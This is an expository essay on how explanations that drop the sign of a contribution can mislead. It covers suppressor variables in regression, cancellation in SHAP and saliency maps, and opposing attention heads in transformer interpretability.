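# Suppression and cancellation: why model explanations that ignore sign can mislead

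## Signed contributions and what is lost when the sign is dropped

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is usually a list of scores, one for each input (a pixel, a blood-pressure reading, a word) or internal part of the model. The size of a score represents how much that input or part mattered. Most methods also give each score a sign, which shows whether the item raised or lowered the output. An unsigned explanation drops the sign and ranks or displays the items by absolute size. This causes problems in models that work partly by subtraction, where an input can be used to cancel noise and an internal part can suppress an answer or erase what an earlier part produced.

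### Two inputs and a subtraction

The smallest case needs only two inputs. A signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$ vary independently of each other, and an instrument records

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the perfect predictor of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights +1 and −1. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) used this example to warn brain researchers against drawing maps from classifier weights. One channel records a brain response mixed with the heartbeat, and the other records the heartbeat alone. Their weights are equal in size, but $x_2$ on its own carries no information about $s$. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations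 of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a version with epilepsy, in which a model that detects seizures in one brain region may do better if it also uses a probe that records noise in an unaffected region. Common explanation methods may then highlight both regions.

The input $x_2$ is what regression theory calls a suppressor variable, a predictor that improves a prediction mainly by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. If $d$ has four times the variance of $s$, then $x_1$ alone has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, with the signal. Adding $x_2$ raises the correlation to 1, so the prediction depends heavily on an input that is unrelated to the target.

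In a linear model, the natural score for an input on a single reading is its contribution, which is the weight times the input's distance from its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for one common form of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among those who produced it. The contributions below assume averages of zero and a signal fixed at 2.

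| $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | +7 | −5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| −5 | −3 | −5 | −3 | +5 | 2 |

The net is the sum of the contributions with their signs kept. When $d$ is 5, the opposing mass (the total size of the contributions that push against the output) is also 5, and the cancellation ratio, which is the opposing mass divided by the net, is 2.5. When $d$ is −5, the pure-noise input makes the only positive contribution, and the input that contains the signal makes a negative one. The sign of a contribution shows whether an input raises or lowers the output for one reading, but not whether the input is related to $s$.

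### The same sum inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose internal arithmetic is also largely addition. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks, each made of many small units, transform what is already at the position. No component can overwrite the stream, so a component can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and units do this.

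At the last layer, the model compares the stream with one fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token's logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often explain the difference between two logits. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, includes a standard test sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct next word is "Mary", and a natural readout (the number to explain) is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

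Write $u_M$ and $u_J$ for the output directions of the two names, $e$ for the embedding and $o_i$ for the vector that component $i$ adds. Then

$$R = (u_M - u_J)\cdot\Big(e + \sum_i o_i\Big) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = (u_M - u_J)\cdot o_i .$$

Direct logit attribution reads off the terms $c_i$. A positive term favours "Mary" and a negative one favours "John". A component is inhibitory if its contribution lowers the chosen readout on the inputs under study. Components' terms can be split further: *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's term among the prompt positions the head drew information from. The formula above leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the comparison. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) makes the sum exact by including each run's measured scale in the terms, and applies this method to single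 feed-forward units and single channels of attention heads.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output, but later layers may remove what an earlier one added. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight third-layer heads together remove about 91% of what one first-layer head adds. Direct logit attribution still attributed sizeable contributions to the early head, and opposite contributions to the later heads that offset about 61% of them on average. The researchers then wrote four prompts whose correct answers the early head seemed to favour, and fed that head unrelated text instead. Its measured contribution barely changed, which showed that the contribution did not come from the prompt.

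For this reason researchers also use ablation. They replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then rerun the model to see how the readout changes. If the readout rises, the component was suppressing it. Ablation is a separate measurement from attribution, and the two can differ by a lot. When Oskin removed the largest contributors to a prediction, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components compensated for the rest, which is called self-repair.

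Rerunning a large model once for every component is expensive. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate of what would happen if a component took its value from another input. If $M$ is the readout as a function of a component's value $a$, and $\delta$ is the change in that value, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the slope of the readout at $a$. A single backward pass through the network supplies the slopes for all components at once. The estimate assumes a straight line where the network curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, and that once this term is about as large as the estimate, it can reverse the sign. A minus sign from attribution patching is therefore weaker evidence of opposition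 than a minus sign from an actual intervention.

Researchers use such scores to pick out a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. To test it they ablate everything outside the circuit and compute its faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the readout and "empty" means that every component is ablated. A value of 1 matches the full model. A circuit that leaves out the inhibitory components can score above 1, since nothing in it pushes against the answer.

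### Three separate problems

Complaints about unsigned explanations tend to run together three problems with different causes.

When the sign of a contribution is dropped, −5 becomes 5, and a component that opposes an output can look like one that supports it. Oskin notes that a ranking by absolute contribution selects large negative contributors, whose removal can raise the logit of the token they are supposed to explain. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small open models from the Pythia family prompts with four labelled examples and a fifth item to label, using two families of hidden rules. Wang intervened on single heads to sort them into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it, then listed the 20 heads with the largest absolute ablation effect in each model. For one family of rules, the lists included 9 of the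 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. For the other, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. The absolute effects alone could not show whether the lists included more cancellers or more writers.

Keeping the sign fixes this, as long as the explanation also states the readout and the inputs. Opposing heads also appear in other cases, for example in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, but a head that opposes the correct answer on one task can support it on another. When the task changed to finding antonyms, one group of Wang's cancelling heads supported the correct answer, and removing the group lowered that answer's logit by 1.56.

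A model can also give credit to an input that is unrelated to the target, and the sign of the weight doesn't reveal this. Such a suppressor had a weight of −1 in the two-input example, but its weight can also be positive. In a second example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, two classes of data differ in their average on $x_1$ (1.5 against −1.5) and have the same average on $x_2$, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ a positive weight, twice as large as that of $x_1$. The class label correlates with $x_1$ at 0.83, with $x_2$ at 0.04 and with the weighted combination at 0.92. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. If $x_1 = y - x_2$, with $x_2$ independent of the target $y$, the perfect predictor is $x_1 + x_2$, with weights +1 and +1. If the two inputs were independent of each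 other, a model with the same weights would be adding up two pieces of evidence. Distinguishing these two cases requires the data, because the weights are identical.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) illustrates the practical risk with a disease marker whose baseline level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. An explanation that lists sex as important describes the model's calculation correctly, but a doctor who concludes that sex predicts the disease is wrong. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, such as a watermark that appears on images of one class. The two call for different responses because the watermark, unlike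 a suppressor, is associated with the label in the training data, and a model that relies on it may fail wherever that association breaks.

Finally, large contributions of opposite sign can cancel when they are added up, so even an analysis that keeps the sign can miss them. In the smallest of Wang's models, on one family of rules, removing the eight writers lowered the readout (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one) by 0.25, and removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all fourteen changed it by 0.00, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to +0.07. An auditor who tested only the whole group would have reported that it did not matter, yet removing the cancellers alone raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the opposing mass was a median of seven times the net, which suggests that cancellation is heavy in ordinary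 predictions too.

Summation also happens in routine steps of the analysis, where it is easy to overlook. A circuit study may give each edge (a connection between components) one score for the whole prompt. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), adding signed scores over token positions cancelled 7 to 13% of their total size. Averaging over prompts has the same effect. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that, on the Mary-and-John task, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had positive scores on some of ten samples and negative scores on others. In the two-input example, if $s$ and $d$ both average zero over many readings, the signed contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ also average zero, so neither input gets any credit. Averaging absolute values, as Chen and colleagues do to rank genes in one of their experiments, avoids this cancellation but again loses the direction of each effect.

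Researchers treat these cases in four main ways. Some rank components by the size of their effect, so a strong component is included whether it raises or lowers the output. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) does this for protein models. Oskin keeps the sign and counts how many components it takes to account for most of the net effect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues require that a feature independent of the target receive zero importance, which they call the statistical association property. Others judge an input by what the model uses and by the causal structure behind the data. Chen and colleagues take this approach, arguing that an explanation of the model itself should credit the inputs its function uses.

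## Suppressor variables in regression

The study of inputs that work by subtraction began in psychological testing, where researchers combined test scores in a regression to predict success at work or school. In *The prediction of personal adjustment* (1941), Horst described how a test with no correlation with the outcome can still improve the prediction if it correlates with the other tests. Horst named such variables suppressors, as Tzelgov and Henik recount in *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991). The natural rule of keeping only the tests that correlate with the outcome would discard them.

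Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, quote the original reasoning that most useful tests also measure something irrelevant to the outcome, and that a suppressor removes this irrelevant part, usually through a negative weight. This matches the two-input subtraction above. Mendershausen described "clearing variates" with the same function in 1939, shortly before Horst.

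Textbooks often illustrate suppression with pilot selection. Mechanical, numerical and spatial tests predicted success in flight training, while a verbal test hardly did. But the first three tests were taken with pencil and paper, so scores on them depended partly on reading ability. Subtracting some of the verbal score corrected for this and improved the prediction. The example concerns research from the Second World War and comes from Horst's textbook *Psychological Measurement and Prediction* (1966), though writers usually credit it to Horst's 1941 monograph.

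### The arithmetic with two predictors

Suppose that a regression predicts an outcome $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Three correlations then determine the result: $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ between each predictor and the outcome, and $r_{12}$ between the predictors. Each predictor's correlation with the outcome is the sum of its own weight and a part that it owes to the other predictor:

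$$r_{y1} = \beta_1 + r_{12}\,\beta_2, \qquad r_{y2} = \beta_2 + r_{12}\,\beta_1 .$$

Solving for the weights gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{y1} - r_{y2}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{r_{y2} - r_{y1}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}, \qquad R^2 = \beta_1 r_{y1} + \beta_2 r_{y2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains.

Correlated predictors usually carry some of the same information, so each predictor's weight is smaller than its correlation with the outcome. Nickerson and Brown (2019) call this redundancy in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*. In their example, two predictors correlate 0.44 and 0.33 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other, and their weights are 0.38 and 0.10. Suppression departs from this pattern in three standard ways.

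| Type | $r_{y1}$ | $r_{y2}$ | $r_{12}$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $R^2$ | $r_{y1}^2 + r_{y2}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Net (negative) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.594 | −0.156 | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Reciprocal (cooperative) | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.250 |

Horst described the classical type. By itself $x_2$ predicts nothing, but adding it raises $R^2$ from 0.25 to 0.333. Its weight need not be negative, since reversing the scale of $x_2$ changes the weight to +0.333 without changing the predictions. Pandey and Elliott describe a real case that comes close, from Walker's (2003) study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, the administrators' education level had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary. Adding it to a regression with other predictors, such as age,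 still raised $R^2$ from 0.22 to 0.36, and its weight was negative.

In net suppression, $x_2$ has a positive correlation with the outcome and a negative weight. This happens when the correlation between the predictors exceeds the ratio of the smaller outcome correlation to the larger one, which here is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Allison, who teaches regression, first told a correspondent that suppression was impossible when all three correlations were positive. *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (Allison, 2022) corrects this with a counterexample in which outcome correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 and a predictor correlation of 0.60 give weights of about 0.44 and −0.06. Since $\beta_1 = r_{y1} - r_{12}\beta_2$, the weight on $x_1$ is larger than its correlation with the outcome whenever $r_{12}$ and $\beta_2$ have opposite signs.

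Reciprocal suppression has no negative weight in the table, so the signs of the weights do not reveal it either. Suppose that speed and care both make a worker more productive, but fast workers tend to be careless. Speed alone then looks less useful than it is, because fast workers lose some of their advantage through carelessness, and the same applies to care. A regression that includes both traits gives each a larger weight than its correlation with productivity, and explains more than the two traits explain separately. Pandey and Elliott report a case from a study of shame, guilt and aggression in more than 4,000 students (Paulhus and colleagues, 2004). The two emotions were positively correlated but had opposite relations to aggression. Their weights were −0.13 and 0.10 when each was entered alone, and grew to −0.23 and 0.21, without changing sign, when both were in the regression.

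Under suppression, the two terms in the formula for $R^2$, $\beta_1 r_{y1}$ and $\beta_2 r_{y2}$, are a misleading way to divide credit between the predictors. A predictor can improve the fit even when its term is zero or negative. In the classical case, the second term is exactly zero, but removing $x_2$ would lower $R^2$ by 0.083. In the net case, the second term is −0.031, but removing $x_2$ would lower $R^2$ by 0.016.

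### Where the definitions disagree

Later writers extended the term beyond Horst's case in different ways. Darlington (1968) defined a suppressor as a predictor that receives a negative weight when all predictors are scored so that none correlates negatively with the outcome. Conger (1974) defined it as a variable whose inclusion in the regression raises another predictor's weight, and wrote that a suppressor is "not defined by its own regression weight" (quoted in Pandey and Elliott). Velicer (1978) used the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the outcome and the part of a predictor that the other predictors cannot account for. Suppression occurs when the semipartial correlation exceeds the predictor's ordinary correlation with the outcome. With two predictors, this is equivalent to $R^2$ exceeding the sum of the two squared correlations.

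All three definitions cover the classical case. Darlington's leaves out the reciprocal case, where both weights are positive. Velicer's leaves out the net case, where $R^2$ (0.266) is smaller than the sum of the squared correlations (0.29). Conger's covers all three cases.

Shieh (2004), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, put Conger's and Velicer's definitions in the same terms. Write $r_b$ for the correlation of predictor $b$ with the outcome, $s_b$ for its semipartial correlation, and $R_b^2$ for the share of its variance that the other predictors explain. The conditions are

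$$\text{Conger: } \frac{|s_b|}{\sqrt{1 - R_b^2}} > |r_b|, \qquad\qquad \text{Velicer: } |s_b| > |r_b| .$$

The denominator is at most 1, so any case that meets Velicer's condition also meets Conger's. Tzelgov and Henik had already reached this conclusion for two predictors in 1981. Shieh added that Velicer's cases all lie within the smaller group in which each predictor raises the other's weight, and judged Tzelgov and Henik's diagram of the relationship oversimplified.

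When $r_{y1}$ is 0.5 and $r_{12}$ is 0.6, the value of $r_{y2}$ determines which definitions of suppression are met. If $r_{y2}$ is below 0.3, the weight of $x_2$ is negative and the weight of $x_1$ is above 0.5, so Darlington and Conger would both call $x_2$ a suppressor. Below about 0.183, the weight of $x_2$ is also larger in absolute value than $r_{y2}$, which makes the suppression mutual by Conger's definition. Velicer's condition holds only below about 0.167. Once $r_{y2}$ is negative, Darlington's rule requires the analyst to reverse the scale of $x_2$. Both weights are then positive, so neither variable is a suppressor under that rule.

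With three or more predictors, the order in which they are added also matters. Tzelgov and Henik distinguish absolute suppression, in which a predictor's weight rises above its value when it is the only predictor, from relative suppression, in which the weight rises when a new variable is added but stays below that value. If a weight is 0.40 alone, 0.20 after a second variable is added and 0.30 after a third, the third variable is a relative suppressor. Conger noted that one variable can be a negative suppressor for one predictor and a reciprocal suppressor for another, so "suppressor" describes a variable's role in a particular set of predictors.

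*Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) points out that some authors say "enhancement" and others "suppression" for the same phenomenon, because suppressing irrelevant variance in one variable enhances its explanatory power. But the choice of definition has practical consequences. An explanation built from weights reflects the changes in weight that Conger's definition uses. An explanation that removes an input and measures the loss of accuracy is closer to Velicer's definition. The two explanations can disagree about the same model, as they do in net suppression.

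### Prediction, measurement and explanation

Conger and Jackson (1972) distinguished three uses of suppressors: predicting an outcome, measuring a trait more purely, and explaining a relationship. They warned that success at one does not imply success at the others.

In the classical case, prediction and measurement happen to lead to the same combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, up to scale. A test designer would purify $x_1$ by subtracting everything that $x_2$ can account for, which gives $x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The regression computes $0.667x_1 - 0.333x_2$, a multiple of that score. The purified score has a correlation of 0.577 with the outcome, compared with 0.5 for $x_1$ alone.

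In the net case, including $x_2$ in the regression improves the forecast, but using it to purify $x_1$ makes the test a worse predictor. Purifying $x_1$ means subtracting $0.6x_2$, which also removes some relevant variance that the two variables share, so the correlation with the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The regression subtracts only about $0.26x_2$ for each unit of $x_1$, and the correlation rises to 0.515. Whether the purified test is a better measure depends on what the designer wants it to measure, and the correlation with $y$ is not enough to decide that.

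Explanation requires more than prediction, because a weight can help a regression forecast well without measuring an effect. Maassen and Bakker (2001), in *Suppressor Variables in Path Models*, showed that every form of suppression also occurs when researchers use regression to explain. They found it especially likely in models that correct the suppressed variable for measurement error. The formulas above show why. If $r_{y1} = 0.5$, $r_{y2} = 0.3$ and $r_{12} = 0.5$, the weight of $x_2$ is 0.07, an ordinary case of redundancy. If random error makes up 30% of the variance of $x_1$, the standard correction divides both of its correlations by $\sqrt{0.7}$, which raises them to about 0.60, and the weight of $x_2$ becomes −0.09. A researcher who interprets the sign as the direction of an effect would then reverse the conclusion about $x_2$ because of a correction to $x_1$.

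### How analysts look for suppressors

Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, observe that researchers often rely too heavily on regression weights. The simplest remedy is to print each predictor's zero-order correlation (its correlation with the outcome) next to its weight. A weight that is larger than the correlation, or has the opposite sign, indicates suppression. Readers can identify all three types in the table above this way.

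*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* uses a longer check to test whether emotional coping is a suppressor. It looks for a weak correlation with the outcome and stronger ones with the other predictors, then for increases in the other predictors' weights when emotional coping is added. It also examines emotional coping's own weight and tests for collinearity, or excessive correlation among the predictors. The usual collinearity statistic, the variance inflation factor, equals $1/(1 - r_{12}^2)$ with two predictors, and analysts commonly worry when it exceeds 5. It can rule out collinearity as a source of unstable weights, but it cannot detect suppression because it does not involve the outcome. It is only 1.33, 1.56 and 1.10 in the classical, net and reciprocal examples.

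Another common aid is the structure coefficient, which is the correlation between a predictor and the regression's predicted outcome and equals $r_{yi}/R$. According to *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, a large weight with a small structure coefficient indicates suppression, and a small weight with a large structure coefficient indicates collinearity.

Commonality analysis instead divides $R^2$ into parts. A predictor's unique part is the amount by which $R^2$ would fall without it, and the common part is what remains. For two predictors,

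$$U_1 = R^2 - r_{y2}^2, \qquad U_2 = R^2 - r_{y1}^2, \qquad C = r_{y1}^2 + r_{y2}^2 - R^2 .$$

*Association between Personality Traits and Sleep Quality in Young Korean Women* shows the ordinary case, in which the common part is positive. Five personality traits explained 5% of the variance in sleep quality. Of that explained variance, 38% was unique to individual traits and 62% was shared. Unlike a variance, the common part $C$ can be negative, because it is a difference between amounts of explained variance. A negative $C$ means that the predictors explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

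| Type | Structure coefficients | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.87 and 0.00 | 0.333 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Net | 0.97 and 0.39 | 0.226 | 0.016 | +0.024 |
| Reciprocal | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.264 | 0.194 | −0.104 |

Structure coefficients and commonality analysis each miss one kind of suppression. Structure coefficients reveal the classical suppressor, which has a regression weight of −0.333 but a structure coefficient of zero, and the net suppressor, whose weight and structure coefficient have opposite signs. In the reciprocal case, they look ordinary. With two predictors, the common part $C$ is negative exactly when Velicer's condition holds, so commonality analysis detects the reciprocal case but misses the net one. A negative $C$ is therefore good evidence of suppression, but a positive $C$ does not rule it out.

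Researchers often combine these methods. In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, intelligence, visual sensitivity and gender together explained 17% of the variance in scores on an emotion recognition test. Every common part that involved gender was negative, which supported an earlier indication in the same data that gender was a suppressor. *The Interrelations Between Social Class, Personal Relative Deprivation, and Prosociality* reports mutual suppression in studies of helpful behaviour. People who felt worse off than others were less helpful. People of higher status were also slightly less helpful, but they tended to feel less deprived. In each study, feelings of deprivation and subjective status both predicted helpfulness better when they were in the same regression than when each was used alone.

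Sampling error complicates all of these comparisons. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) tests whether models represent "up" differently in phrases that are frequent or predictable. In three of ten conditions, frequency and predictability were correlated strongly enough to reverse the sign of the weaker predictor's weight. But when each predictor was fitted alone, only one of the three conditions showed the disagreement with the joint model that suppression implies. In that condition, the effect of frequency was probably negative when fitted alone (95.8% of the estimated distribution lay below zero), but in the joint model it leaned positive and was too uncertain to interpret. A high enough correlation between the predictors was therefore only a reason to look further, since a weak correlation may be indistinguishable from zero.

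### Why automatic selection can miss them

Many analysts use an algorithm to choose the predictors. Forward selection starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most, as long as the improvement passes a significance test called the partial F test. Backward elimination starts with all of them and removes those that fail the test. Stepwise selection combines the two.

Forward selection can find a classical suppressor, but only after the variable it corrects is in the model, and only with enough data. In the classical example with 100 people, the F value for $x_2$ after $x_1$ is about 12, above the required 4. With 30 people it is 3.4, so the algorithm leaves $x_2$ out. A worse failure occurs when neither variable looks useful alone. If $r_{y1} = 0.1$, $r_{y2} = 0$ and $r_{12} = 0.99$, the two predictors together explain half of the variance in the outcome. But in a sample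 of 50, neither passes the test by itself, so forward selection stops with an empty model.

*Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) describes the general condition that suppression violates. A measure of fit is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a predictor adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The classical suppressor instead adds nothing to an empty model and 0.083 to a model that contains $x_1$. Suppression doesn't change a given model's predictions, but it makes an important feature harder for an algorithm to identify.

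Screening variables by their correlation with the outcome carries the same risk. One simulation in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) has three predictors with coefficients of 5 and a suppressor with a coefficient of $-15\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ sets how strongly the predictors correlate. At $\rho = 0.9$, the suppressor's coefficient is about −14.2, nearly three times the size of the others, but its correlation with the outcome is exactly zero, so ranking by correlation can't distinguish it from a useless variable.

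Hamilton (1987) recommended backward elimination for this reason, since it starts with all the predictors present. In the example with correlations of 0.1, 0 and 0.99, it would keep both predictors. Shieh objected that the partial F test measures whether a predictor's contribution is distinguishable from zero, not whether other predictors have enlarged it. In data on homicide rates in 20 cities, the weight of population size nearly doubled when poverty and unemployment were added to the regression, and population size met both Conger's and Velicer's conditions for suppression. Its p-value was 0.25, so backward elimination would drop it. Poverty and unemployment passed the test, and neither showed suppression. With only 20 cities, dropping population size may well be right for prediction, but the analyst would miss the suppression.

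Pandey and Elliott therefore advise researchers to keep every predictor that theory supports, even if its correlation with the outcome is zero. They acknowledge that each extra predictor reduces the statistical power to detect the effects of the others.

### Confounding and mediation

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) showed that suppression, confounding and mediation are measured the same way, by comparing a predictor's coefficient before and after a third variable enters the regression. A confounder causes both the predictor and the outcome, and a mediator carries the predictor's effect to the outcome. Adjusting for either usually shrinks the coefficient. If the coefficient instead grows or changes sign, the third variable is a suppressor, whatever its causal role.

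A confounder can reverse a comparison. In Nickerson and Brown's example of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). It looked worse overall because surgeons had used it on most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Such a reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, and Nickerson and Brown prove that for tables of three yes-or-no variables it is equivalent to net suppression. They reject the further claim, which *Submodularity in Statistics* also makes, that Lord's paradox is the same problem. Lord's paradox arises when two ways of analysing a change over time give different answers about a difference between groups.

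Suppression through a mediator is called inconsistent mediation because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In a well-known illustration, more intelligent factory workers make fewer errors at a given level of boredom, but they also get bored more easily, and boredom causes errors. Let $x_2$ be intelligence, $x_1$ boredom and $y$ errors, with the correlations of the classical example. The direct effect of intelligence is then −0.333 and the indirect effect through boredom is $0.5 \times 0.667$, or +0.333, so the total effect is zero.

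The pilot tests could produce the same three correlations, with $x_2$ as verbal ability, $x_1$ as the spatial test and $y$ as success in training. But verbal ability has no effect on flying. It only affects scores on the spatial test, so a course that improved candidates' reading would not change how well they fly. Among the factory workers, intelligence does reduce errors, and a manager who made the work less boring would see fewer of them. The weights are 0.667 and −0.333 in both cases, and nothing in the regression distinguishes one case from the other. Gjølbye and colleagues address cases like the pilot tests by separating a linear model's weights from the pattern that the signal produces in the inputs, while *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors causally, through paths that contain a collider (a variable with two causes).

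## The case for ranking by the size of the effect

Screening predictors by their correlation with the outcome discards suppressors. Ranking by the absolute size of each effect on the model keeps them, because an input or component that the model relies on scores highly whether it raises or lowers the output. Many standard tools rank this way, mainly because positive and negative scores can cancel when an analyst adds them up. Some researchers also argue that a full account of a mechanism has to include the parts that lower the output.

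### Averages that come to zero

An analyst who wants to know which inputs matter overall has to reduce each input's scores, one per row of data, to a single number. The scores often come from SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced as a way to divide a single prediction among the inputs using Shapley values. For a linear model, the common version of SHAP gives the same contributions as in the two-input example. Each contribution is proportional to the input's distance from its average, so the signed mean is zero for every input, whether its weight is 0.001 or 1,000.

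Suppose that $s$ and $d$ in the two-input example are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The scores are $\phi_1 = x_1$ and $\phi_2 = -x_2$, and their mean absolute values are well above zero:

$$E|\phi_1| = E|s+d| = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13, \qquad E|\phi_2| = E|d| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80 .$$

For this reason, the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines an input's global importance as the mean of its absolute scores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science and note that practitioners commonly use these averages to decide which inputs to drop.

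The suppressor $x_2$ receives a large share of the total:

$$\frac{0.80}{1.13 + 0.80} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 41\% .$$

The share assigned to $x_2$ grows with the noise. It is 47% when $d$ has four times the variance of $s$, and it approaches one half as the variance of $d$ increases. A defender of absolute ranking would accept this result because the model computes $x_1 - x_2$ and needs both inputs. When $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, removing $x_2$ would reduce the correlation between the model's output and the signal from 1 to 0.71. A score of zero for $x_2$ would encourage the analyst to delete it.

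A small mean absolute value still doesn't guarantee that an input is safe to delete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on ring-shaped data in which one input scores zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. SHAP combines values from different rows, which produces points off the ring, and the researchers chose the function's values at those points to hide the dependence. They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, and prove that a small mean absolute score then justifies discarding the input. No such result could hold for the signed mean, because it can be zero however strongly a linear model depends on the input.

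### Absolute gradients in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers adopted absolute values earlier. The saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) use the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel, and later accounts such as *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) explain that a larger magnitude means a more important pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) gives a reason to ignore the sign: a dark ball on a bright background produces a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although the classifier should recognise a ball in both. Absolute values gave clearer pictures on varied photographs, but the sign is worth showing for a set of handwritten digits that are always white, because its meaning there is consistent.

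Other methods discard negative values. Guided backpropagation removes them as it carries the gradient back through the network. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, computes one weight for each channel of a late layer, adds up the weighted channels at each location, and replaces negative totals with zero. This is more drastic than dropping the sign, because evidence against the class then looks the same as no evidence. In the two-input example with $s = 2$ and $d = 5$, a display of only positive contributions would show $x_1$ at 7 without showing why the output is only 2. With $d = -5$, it would show only $x_2$, which is pure noise. A display of absolute values would show both inputs in both cases.

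### Effects lost in signed sums

Language-model researchers have to combine scores too, since a component has a separate effect on each prompt and often at each token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate these effects by attribution patching and take the absolute value for each prompt before averaging. A component that raises the readout by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest then scores 2, whereas averaging the signed effects would give it a score of zero. They report that effects often cancel across prompts on the Mary-and-John task, but they did not test how many important components a signed average would miss.

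In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to test one at a time. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank the candidates by the estimated size of their effects and run real interventions from the top of the list down. Ranking a candidate too high wastes one test, but ranking it too low may mean it is never tested, so it makes sense to choose a score that rarely underestimates the effect.

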